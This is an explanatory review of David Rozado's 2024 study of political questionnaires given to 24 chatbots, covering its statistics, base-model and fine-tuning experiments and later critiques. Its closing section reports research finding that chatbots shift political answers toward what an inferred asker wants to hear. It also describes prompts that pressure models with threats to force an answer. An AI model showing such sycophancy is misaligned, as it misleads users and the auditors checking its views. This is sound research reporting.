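# David Rozado's "The Political Preferences of LLMs" (PLOS ONE, 2024)

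## How the study tested 24 chatbots and what they scored

In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that most of the chatbots scored left of center on most of the questionnaires. The chatbots came from many companies and included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Grok from Elon Musk's X, and freely downloadable models such as Llama 2, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen. All of them date from 2023 or the first weeks of 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

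A chatbot of this kind starts as a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. In the first training stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may answer a question with three more questions. Developers then train it further to answer users. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning, further training rewards the answers that people or another model rate highly. "Post-training" covers everything after pretraining, and it varies: as Rozado points out in his newsletter summary of the study, some of the 24 chatbots had no reinforcement learning at all. (He also tested five base models and fine-tuned three models of his own, to look for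 the source of the lean.)

A political orientation test turns answers to political questions into a position on one or more scales. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes two of the best known. The Political Compass Test asks people how far they agree with 62 statements, on subjects from globalization to abortion, and gives an economic score and a social score. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups along a single line, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

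Rozado is an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand. He earned his doctorate in computer science from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2011, according to his profile at the University of Buckingham, where he is an honorary research fellow. He also writes reports for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York.

The 2024 study grew out of a smaller one. In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish, and all but the Nolan Test placed its answers on the left. When asked directly about its politics, ChatGPT often claimed to have none. Rozado had to enter the questions by hand, so he could not repeat the tests much, and he wrote that automated access would allow proper estimates of how much the scores vary. The 2024 study repeated its tests and added 23 chatbots. Rozado posted it as a preprint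 on 2 February 2024 and revised it on 2 June, and *PLOS ONE* published it on 31 July.

### The procedure

Rozado chose the tests by their ranking in Google's search results and, for two of them, by their academic background. The eleven were:

- the Political Compass Test
- the Political Spectrum Quiz
- the World's Smallest Political Quiz
- the Political Typology Quiz
- the Political Coordinates Test
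- the Eysenck Political Test (academic background)
- the Ideologies Test
- the 8 Values Test
- the Nolan Test (academic background)
- the iSideWith quiz, US edition
- the iSideWith quiz, UK edition

A high search ranking shows that a test is popular, but not that it measures politics well. Rozado concedes that any one of these tests can be faulted, and says that is why he used so many.

Rozado started from the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers side by side. For variety, he left out near-duplicates, such as successive releases of GPT-3.5, and added some models missing from the leaderboard, including Grok. Between December 2023 and January 2024, he used scripts to give each of the 24 chatbots each of the 11 tests ten times, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. The tests contain 401 questions between them, so he put 96,240 questions to the chatbots,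 not counting repeats.

Rozado asked each question in a new chat so that earlier questions and answers couldn't influence the response. The script added an opening phrase before the question and its list of allowed answers, and a closing phrase after them. It chose these at random from 18 neutral openings and 28 neutral closings. One closing phrase, which Brookings later reused, was "make sure you answer with one of the options above". Choosing the phrases at random guards against one phrasing biasing every answer in the same direction.

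Chatbots do not always reply with the exact words of an option. Rozado therefore had a second model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, read each reply and decide which allowed answer it expressed, a task called stance detection. He checked this on a random sample of 119 replies that he rated himself. The two sets of ratings agreed 93% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

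κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agreed. The two printed figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly a fifth of the replies. The sorting step therefore looks reliable for the 24 chatbots, with the small reservation that the only human rater was the study's author.

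Some replies, which Rozado calls invalid responses, matched none of the options, usually because the chatbot said it had no political preferences. After an invalid response, the script asked again, up to ten times. If all ten attempts failed, it left the question blank, or entered a random answer on the three tests that do not accept blanks. It entered random answers 105 times, for about 0.1% of all questions.

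Invalid responses averaged 11% across the chatbots, but the rate was below 1% for Gemini, 31% for Claude Instant and 33% for GPT-4. The scores for Claude Instant and GPT-4 therefore reflect answers they gave after a script pressed them, and critics object to that kind of pressure on principle. Refusal rates also change between releases. When Brookings gave two of the tests to newer chatbots using Rozado's wording, only Gemini consistently refused.

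Rozado checked the stability of the scores in two ways. First, he repeated the tests with the temperature (the setting that controls how random replies are) lowered from 0.7 to 0.1, longer replies allowed and the closing phrase dropped. Invalid responses rose to 20% on average, but the test results barely changed. He also computed a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a chatbot's ten scores divided by their mean. The median for the chatbots was 6.7%. For a chatbot that averages −3.69 on the Political Compass, that would be a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point across runs.

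### Reading one score: the Political Compass

The economic axis of the Political Compass runs from −10 on the left to 10 on the right. The 24 chatbots averaged −3.69, with a standard deviation of 1.74, which is a measure of how widely they scatter around that average. Is −3.69 far from zero? Rozado answers with a one-sample t-test, which divides the distance from zero by the uncertainty of the average. That uncertainty, the standard error, shrinks as the number of models grows:

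standard error = 1.74 ÷ √24 = 0.355

t = −3.69 ÷ 0.355 = −10.4

If the true average were zero and the 24 scores were independent, a t-statistic this extreme would occur less than once in a billion tries.

Cohen's d is the average score divided by the standard deviation (−3.69 ÷ 1.74 = −2.1), so it doesn't depend on the number of models. By convention, anything beyond 0.8 in either direction is a large effect. The average chatbot scored about two standard deviations to the left of the scale's midpoint. Rozado's check found no sign that the scores depart from a bell curve. If they do follow one, we would expect fewer than one chatbot in 24 to score on the economic right.

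This d is scaled by the spread among chatbots (1.74), so it doesn't measure the distance between chatbots and people. Chatbots may well differ from each other less than people do. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found this in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, when they gave eight recent models a survey of basic beliefs about the world. A narrow spread makes d large even when the average is only moderately to the left, as −3.69 seems to be on a scale that runs ten points to each side of zero.

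### The other scales

The table gives the scores on the seven tests that place a test-taker on one or more axes. Negative numbers mean left, libertarian or non-interventionist on the first three tests.

| Test | Axis | Neutral value | Mean | Standard deviation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | economic | 0 | −3.69 | 1.74 | −2.13 |
| | social | 0 | −4.19 | 1.63 | −2.57 |
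| Political Spectrum Quiz | left–right | 0 | −3.19 | 1.57 | −2.03 |
| | culture war | 0 | −3.19 | 1.55 | −2.06 |
| | foreign policy | 0 | −1.99 | 1.89 | −1.05 |
| | authoritarian–libertarian | 0 | no significant lean | | |
| Political Coordinates | left–right | 0 | −11.43 | 10.68 | −1.07 |
| | libertarian–communitarian | 0 | −22.47 | 15.54 | −1.45 |
| Eysenck | social democrat–conservative | 0 | −11.68 | 7.24 | −1.61 |
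| | tender-minded–tough-minded | 0 | 35.61 (printed as 3.61) | 19.07 | 1.87 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | economic | 50 | 33.25 | 15.91 | −1.05 |
| | personal | 50 | 70.79 | 22.17 | 0.94 |
| Nolan Test | economic | 50 | no significant lean | | |
| | personal | 50 | 57.35 | 8.53 | 0.86 |
| Political Typology Quiz | right–left | 5 | 6.23 | about 1.15 (printed as 5.09) | 1.08 |

The tests use scales of different lengths, so their raw means cannot be compared directly. Cohen's d is safer to compare. On the main left–right or economic axis, it runs from about −1 to about −2 on every test in the table except the Nolan Test and the Typology Quiz. On the Typology Quiz, higher scores are further left, and d is +1.08.

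The chatbots showed no significant lean either way on the authoritarian–libertarian axis of the Political Spectrum Quiz, but the similar-sounding social axis of the Political Compass produced the largest effect size (d) in the study. This is probably because the Spectrum Quiz puts cultural questions on a separate culture-war axis, where the chatbots leaned clearly liberal, while the Political Compass includes traditional morality in its social score. The finding that the chatbots are libertarian is therefore weaker than the finding that they are left of center, and it depends on what a test counts as liberty.

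Two figures in the published version are wrong. The smaller error is in the Eysenck tender-minded mean, printed as 3.61 with a confidence interval of 27.98 to 43.24, which is impossible because a mean must lie within its own interval. The midpoint of that interval is 35.61, which also reproduces the printed t of 9.15, so the printed mean is evidently missing a 5.

The more confusing error is in the Political Typology Quiz results, where *PLOS ONE* prints a standard deviation of 5.09 alongside a mean of 6.23 and a 95% confidence interval of 5.77 to 6.69. Scores between 1 and 9 can't spread that widely. The interval gives a standard deviation of about 1.15 (its half-width of 0.46 divided by 1.96 is a standard error of 0.235, which is then multiplied by √24). The printed t of 5.27 and d of 1.08 give nearly the same number if the neutral value is 5, the middle of Pew's nine groups. With a standard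 deviation of 5.09, t would have been about 1.2 and the lean would have been indistinguishable from chance. The corrected figure supports the finding, so the misprint matters mainly to anyone who copies the number into a later analysis.

The mean score of 6.23 is slightly to the left of Pew's middle group, and individual chatbots scored on both sides of that group. Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, reported that in the preprint's results one of Meta's models was classified as "Establishment Liberal" and another as "Ambivalent Right". Grok, in its "fun mode", was classified as a "Democratic Mainstay", further left than the median model, although Musk had built it as an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke".

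### Parties and ideologies

Four of the tests measure how much a test-taker agrees with each of several parties or ideologies, so they have no midpoint to test scores against. Rozado analyzed these with analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the average scores for each party or ideology with the spread of scores within each. He then compared them in pairs, counting a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001.

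The UK edition of iSideWith showed the clearest split. The chatbots' agreement with each of Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin differed significantly from their agreement with either the Conservatives or the Democratic Unionists. Party accounted for 89% of the variation in scores (eta-squared = 0.89), and which chatbot was answering made little difference. In the US edition, eta-squared was 0.82, and the Democratic and Green parties separated from the Republican and Libertarian parties. Eta-squared was also 0.82 for the 8 Values Test, with equality, internationalism, liberty and progress on one side and markets, nation, authority and tradition on the other.

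Results on the Ideologies Test were less pronounced and fit a moderate lean better than a radical one. Scores for the "hard right" category differed significantly from those for the other three, and progressivism differed from "right liberalism", but no other pair differed significantly.

The analysis in this part of the study wrongly treats every score as independent. Each chatbot supplies a score for every party, and the categories on the 8 Values Test come in opposed pairs, so a point for equality is a point taken from markets. Rozado's own checks also found uneven spread on one test and scores that did not follow a bell curve on another. The effects are so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse their direction, but the exact p-values deserve little weight.

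### The Nolan Test

The Nolan Test classified most of the chatbots as centrists. Their scores on its economic axis did not differ significantly from the neutral value of 50. Their scores on its personal axis averaged 57.35, a mild tilt toward personal freedom that Rozado calls borderline.

The Nolan Test result is hard to reconcile with that of the World's Smallest Political Quiz, which has the same economic and personal axes and the same neutral value. The same chatbots scored 33.25 on that quiz's economic axis, well below the middle, and most of them fell in its "Progressive" region. Since the axes match, the difference presumably comes from the questions and how each quiz scores the answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the Nolan Test was also the only exception with ChatGPT a year earlier.

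The chatbot scores alone cannot show whether the Nolan Test pulls everyone toward the middle or the other tests push everyone to the left. Only the scores of a representative group of people on the same tests could settle that. Rozado left the question open in 2024 and called for more work on the validity of such tests. In a later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, he acknowledged that political orientation tests inevitably have "their own calibration biases". The designers of each test choose where zero falls on its scale, and that need not be where the average voter stands. Still, the results of the other ten tests all lean left. Those tests come from only six publishers, since two are editions of the same iSideWith quiz and four come from one website, IDRlabs, but an error shared by all six seems less likely than an insensitive Nolan Test.

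### Why 24 chatbots are not 24 independent cases

The t-tests assume that the 24 scores are independent. Rozado avoided the most basic violation of this assumption by averaging each chatbot's ten runs into one score, so his sample size is 24 rather than 240. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, warns that counting repeated answers from one model as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

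But many of the chatbots are related. OpenHermes 2.5, one of the 24, is a further-trained version of Mistral 7B, and Mistral's own models are in the sample too. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that developers pretrain even unrelated models on much the same material, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and train newer models partly on the output of older ones. Rozado suggests that ChatGPT's leanings may have spread to other chatbots in this way, though he doubts that this could explain the leanings of all of them.

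*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The questions tested knowledge, so the 60% figure can't be applied to political answers, but there is no obvious reason to expect those to be more independent.

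Other researchers have adjusted their methods. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say that their models "are not independent draws" and report how many models agree. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), a study of creativity, tested 22 models but used only seven in its statistics, one from each family.

If, for illustration, Rozado's 24 chatbots amount to only seven independent cases with the same average and spread, t on the economic axis of the Political Compass shrinks from −10.4 to about −5.6 (−2.12 × √7). The probability of such a result by chance then rises from under one in a billion to roughly one in a thousand, which would still be good evidence of a lean. But there may be fewer than seven independent cases. If a common source, such as the same web text or style of post-training, produced the lean in every chatbot, the agreement between companies that Rozado found so striking is closer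 to one observation than to 24. The average of −3.69 is still a fair description of those 24 chatbots in the winter of 2023–24, because independence matters only for predicting how another chatbot with different training would score.

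## Base models, fine-tuning and where the lean comes from

If a common source produced the lean in all 24 chatbots, it could be the pretraining text or the post-training that followed. Base models can help separate the two because they have had only pretraining. If they already lean left, post-training cannot be the whole cause. Rozado therefore gave the same eleven tests, ten times each, to five base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 families, and compared their scores with those that random answers would earn. The base models scored very close to the center, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from the random ones.

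### Why a center score is weak evidence of neutrality

Base models often continue a question instead of answering it, and 42% of their replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the chatbots. Ending the prompts with phrases such as "I select the answer:" helped only modestly. When Rozado repeated the tests without these phrases, the invalid rate rose to 60%, and according to his preprint, two of the Llama 2 models could not finish the tests.

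The model used to sort replies into the allowed answers, gpt-3.5-turbo, also did poorly with base models. On a sample of 110 base-model replies, its labels matched Rozado's own only 56% of the time (kappa 0.41), compared with 93% for the chatbots.

Errors like these push a score toward the center. Suppose that a share q of the recorded answers is random, and that random answers average out to zero:

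measured score ≈ (1 − q) × real score

If every misread reply counts as random, q is 0.44, and a base model with a real score of −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, the chatbots' average, would have a measured score of about −2.1. That is still clearly left, so misreading alone could not hide a lean as strong as the chatbots'. But q is probably higher than 0.44, because a reply can be random even when the script reads it correctly. Language models tend to favor certain option labels, such as "Option A", whatever the question, and a base model that does this produces valid answers with no political content.

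Rozado points out that, even without noise, a center score can come either from consistently moderate answers or from strong left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. He thinks the base models' scores came from canceling. But in his 2025 report, which used other methods, he found a very mild left lean in base models on three of four measures.

### From "preliminary evidence" to "inconclusive"

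Rozado interpreted these results more cautiously in the published paper than in the preprint. In the abstract of the February 2024 preprint, he cited "preliminary evidence" that political preferences enter mostly after pretraining, and counted his fine-tuning experiment as further support. In the *PLOS ONE* abstract, he called the base-model results "inconclusive" and said only that fine-tuning has the potential to embed a political orientation.

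The preprint and the published paper report the same invalid response rates. The published paper adds the comparison with human ratings, which undermines the base-model results more than any other number, and drops two of the preprint's arguments. One was that the lack of any skew is noteworthy given the 20,050 questions put to the base models. But if the answers are random, asking more questions only brings the average score closer to the center.

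Rozado's other argument was an analogy with languages. He had expected unbalanced training text to produce unbalanced base models, and was surprised that it apparently did not. He speculated that models learn less common political views well enough anyway, much as they become good at languages that are rare in their training text. This could explain why a base model can write like a conservative, but not why it would do so as often as it writes like a progressive.

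### Three models with chosen politics

For the fine-tuning experiment, Rozado made three versions of gpt-3.5-turbo with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The table gives the sources and amount of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Published sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*; books by writers such as Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
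| RightWingGPT | magazines such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative*; books by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank; Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Each set also contained gpt-3.5-turbo's answers to political questions, written with the slant Rozado wanted. After training, LeftWingGPT scored on the left, RightWingGPT on the right and DepolarizingGPT nearer the center.

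So a few million tokens of chosen text can move a chatbot's scores in a chosen direction, even against its original lean. This is good evidence about what fine-tuning can do, but it reveals little about how commercial chatbots came to lean left. Nobody outside the companies knows how much political text their fine-tuning data contained, and that data is unlikely to have resembled a collection of articles from opinion magazines. Rozado's models were also trained to answer political questions, a task close to the tests themselves.

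The experiment has no control, such as a model fine-tuned on a similar amount of text with no politics in it. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues included one in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025). They fine-tuned each of four open chatbots (versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3) on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarization and question answering. They then gave the Political Compass to the original and fine-tuned models, for 2,693 completed tests in all.

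Fine-tuning on neutral data changed the scores about as often as fine-tuning on political data. With four models, four tasks and two axes, there are 32 comparisons for each kind of data. The percentages that Kamal and colleagues report imply that the score changed significantly in 26 comparisons after neutral fine-tuning and in 24 after political fine-tuning. A change in score after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that political content caused it.

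But these counts don't give the size or direction of the shifts. LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT moved in opposite directions from the same starting model, which a general side effect of fine-tuning is unlikely to produce. Rozado's result therefore still shows that fine-tuning can steer a model's political scores. Kamal and colleagues add that a company could shift its chatbot's political scores while training it to summarize documents.

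### Comparing base models with their own chatbots

Later studies have compared base models with the chatbots built from them. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested eleven models, including base and instruction-tuned versions from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families. (Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.) They used 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Each statement came in three wordings, one of them with the opposite political meaning, and they asked about each wording in ten ways and three times over. That gave 88,110 responses, most of them free text, which a trained classifier sorted. Their score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right):

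bias = [(agree − disagree on right-wing statements) − (agree − disagree on left-wing statements)] ÷ 2

"Agree" and "disagree" are shares of the valid answers. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a general tendency to agree does not count as a lean.

The instruction-tuned models scored further left than their base versions in all three families, and the base models scored around zero. This matches Rozado's pattern with a better instrument, but the base models' near-zero scores are again uncertain, so the leftward shift after tuning is better established than the starting point. One Llama 2 base model scored moderately left when prompted to "give your opinion" on a statement and far to the right when prompted to "please respond".

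Part of that shift may come from base models' trouble with questionnaires. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) addresses this by putting example questions and answers in the prompt so that the base model can continue the pattern. Without examples, the Llama and OLMo base models gave no yes-or-no answers. With them, instruction tuning had only a small or moderate effect on most of the seven political questions, though it reversed the direction on some, including one about stay-at-home parenting. The examples may themselves pull the base and instruction-tuned models toward the same answers, so this is only weak evidence that the gap is smaller than it looks.

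Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven base models and their chatbots stories about conflicts between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They avoided incoherent replies by measuring the probability that each model assigned to the answers "A" and "B". All but one of the base models put nearly all the probability on those two letters. Six of the seven base models were near neutral between countries, and clear preferences appeared after post-training. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, while the chatbot favored it at odds of about 18 to 1.

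National loyalty differs from left-right politics, but the study shows that post-training can bring out preferences that are hard to find in a base model. Bladon and Bent write that they cannot tell whether post-training installs a bias or makes an existing one measurable. Rozado left the same question open.

### Political text in the training data

Rozado allows that the lean might come from pretraining text and become visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning itself is politically neutral. The base model would then have already learned a left-leaning view of politics but be unable to express it on a questionnaire.

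To investigate where models' political lean comes from, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training data of three open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They sampled documents from the data and used two language models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
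|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

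Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by the widest margin in the post-training data. Ceron and colleagues found that the labeling models missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the real imbalance may be larger. A separate count, which classified news articles by the known leaning of their outlets instead of using a language model, also found more left-leaning material in the three pretraining collections it covered.

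Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' positions on eight policy issues, using 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The OLMo 3 base model took the same side as its post-trained versions, but more weakly, and its position was not statistically significant on two issues. This is the best evidence here that a lean can exist before post-training, but it comes from one model family, because only OLMo 3 had open data and checkpoints for every stage. OLMo 3 is also recent enough that its web text may include writing by earlier chatbots, little of which could have been in the training data for the GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models.

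The models' positions correlated strongly with the positions in their training data, at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't settle what caused the models' lean, because each correlation rests on only eight points, one for each policy issue. The models and the documents also mostly favored the left-wing policies (such as more social welfare) and opposed the right-wing ones (such as restricting migration), so a high correlation largely reflects that both lean left.

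The pretraining collections also resemble each other closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. OLMo 3 would presumably match RefinedWeb, another model's training set, almost as well as it matches its own. Models could also match their data partly because the people who write fine-tuning answers share the outlook of the people who write most of the web. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations associative and do not claim that changing the data would change the models in proportion, which could only be shown by training again on changed data.

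### Annotators, norms and ChatGPT's own writing

Rozado suggests that the lean may be an "unintentional byproduct" of the instructions given to annotators (the people who write or rate example answers for post-training) or of prevailing cultural norms. A model might learn a norm with no explicit political content, such as how to talk politely about social groups, and extend it to political questions. He also writes that his results should not be read as evidence that companies deliberately use post-training to inject political preferences. He is right, because test scores can't show what a company intended.

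Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran the kind of experiment that can show cause, at least for post-training. For its political part they took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. They post-trained three base models on eleven mixtures, from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones, by five different routes, and then calculated

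agreement = Democratic matches ÷ (Democratic matches + Republican matches)

Agreement scores were further from 0.5 than if the models had simply copied the mixture in the data, where 70% Democratic answers would give an agreement of 0.7. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Agreement also moved toward the majority side on questions the training had not covered, though less.

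A modest imbalance in post-training data can therefore become a larger one in the model. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones 6.29 to 1. But partisan documents make up under 3% of that data, whereas Liu and colleagues trained only on opinion questions, so the effect may not be the same size in OLMo 3.

When they trained models on equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, most ended up close to 0.5. A strong hidden lean from pretraining might have shown up in these results, although direct training on political answers could also have overwritten it.

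The same experiments support part of Rozado's suggestion that ChatGPT's lean spread to other chatbots through their training text. Liu and colleagues used their post-trained models to teach smaller ones, which picked up the same preferences even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who trained a chatbot on ChatGPT's answers to ordinary tasks could therefore also pass on its political lean. This would help explain why chatbots from different companies lean the same way, but not where ChatGPT's own lean came from.

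### The aims of alignment

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from alignment, the effort to make models behave as developers intend. Alignment commonly aims at models that are helpful, harmless and honest. He argues that "harmless" in practice means avoiding harm, unfairness and exclusion, the moral concerns that liberals emphasize most. Developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. "Honest" means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which conflicts with positions, such as climate change denial, that are more common on the far right. He concludes that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily" lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment.

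These aims plausibly tilt a model to the left, but the claim that they necessarily do so is too strong. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be harmless and honest, yet it scored fairly close to the center in the tests by Faulborn and colleagues. Expert consensus and harm avoidance can't settle many of the questions that separate left from right, such as how high taxes should be. Conservatives also argue from harm, for instance about crime or abortion. Hagendorff also cites Rozado's study for the view that political bias appears to enter in post-training, but Rozado's base-model results don't support a conclusion that strong.

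For the part about honesty, Hagendorff relies on an experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They tested three existing reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning and had been trained on people's preferences between answers. All three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics, which fits Rozado's suggestion about annotators.

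Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models from base models of three sizes, using four datasets of true and false statements on subjects such as science and everyday facts. They removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the resulting model still favored the left-leaning statements. The strong preference on climate fits Hagendorff's account. But the preference was also strong on labor unions, where people disagree mostly about values, and it reversed on taxes.

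The result fits the pretraining explanation just as well. These reward models started as base models and were trained on almost entirely nonpolitical data, yet a left lean appeared, as Rozado's hypothesis of a hidden lean would predict. Perhaps the base models had learned from the web that accurate writing and left-leaning writing tend to occur together. Fulay and colleagues tested whether simple wording patterns in the datasets could explain the lean, found little support for this except in one dataset, and left the cause open. Repeating the experiment with base models pretrained on politically balanced text would help separate the two explanations.

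## Whether political questionnaires can measure a chatbot

All these explanations assume that chatbots have a political lean and that a questionnaire can detect it. About three weeks after Rozado posted his preprint, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) challenged the use of questionnaires in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to ten chatbots (versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Zephyr, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and varied how they asked.

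At first, Röttger and colleagues listed the four allowed answers without telling the chatbots to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant chatbot, a version of Mistral, answered only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95% said that the model could not have an opinion, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals. Arguing both sides is a reasonable way to answer a political question, but the Political Compass has no option for it. Röttger and colleagues argue that we learn little about a model from a side it takes only under pressure.

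They then added increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the warnings appeared. In Rozado's study, about two thirds of GPT-4's replies were valid. He used different phrases and a higher temperature, and he read replies more flexibly. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

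Rewording the question also changed the scores. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the opening question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that had answered most often. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. That difference is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's chart for the 2020 election. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

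Finally, they asked the two models to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when choosing from a list but mostly disagreed with them when writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were to the right, and most of those on social statements were toward the libertarian side.

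The move to the right may have little to do with politics. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement, so the models may disagree more when they write freely, or agree too readily when they pick from a list. Either tendency would make a model that had agreed with left-wing economic statements appear to move right.

### Rozado's reply

In the published version of his study, Rozado replied to the criticism that models' answers are unstable, saying that the results leaned the same way across repeated runs, models and tests. The median coefficient of variation, his measure of how much a model's scores differ between runs, was 8.03% for the chatbots and base models together. But he conceded that forcing models to choose from set answers is a valid concern, and recommended that future studies look at long, open-ended answers.

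The low variation between runs doesn't show that wording has little effect, because Rozado's script drew new opening and closing phrases for every question. Each run therefore mixed many wordings, and their effects largely canceled out. Averaging over 16 questions, for example, would cut the spread caused by wording to a quarter (1 ÷ √16). Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for all 62 statements, so the effects of wording didn't cancel out in their tests.

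Both sets of results can therefore be right. A chatbot's average score over many wordings can be steady even if its score under any one wording differs from that average by a point or two. The direction of the lean was fairly stable in both studies, but the exact position was not, so a figure such as −3.69 depends on the particular set of phrases Rozado used.

### Answers that depend on the asker

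Neither study told the chatbots who was asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied what they told six newer models about who was asking. (Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.) The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses to the Political Compass, Pew's typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. Pew publishes how Democrats and Republicans answered its surveys, so the researchers could calculate which party's answers each reply was closer to.

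All six models leaned left by default on all three instruments. Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence in which the asker claimed a political identity, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows the results for the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most. The last column comes from a follow-up on 30 questions, in which the models also had to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear.

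| Stated identity of the asker | Questions answered closer to Democrats (range across models) | Guesses that the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70–77% | 75% |
| progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points and moved all six models to the Republican side. On the Political Compass, five of the six crossed to the right, while GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving only from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2.

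Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking, and that they take a bare questionnaire to come from someone who wants left-leaning answers. When the models were asked to describe the likely asker, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher changed the default results by no more than five points.

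The models may instead have taken "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer in that role. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed but doubt that it explains everything. They point out that the default prompt contains no such instruction, yet the models still guessed that the asker wanted the Democratic answer. But a model might guess this because it rates that answer best. They also argue that models with a firm left-wing position should have resisted the conservative sentence, whereas those furthest left moved furthest right. That would also happen if every model obeyed the instruction and ended up in about the same conservative position.

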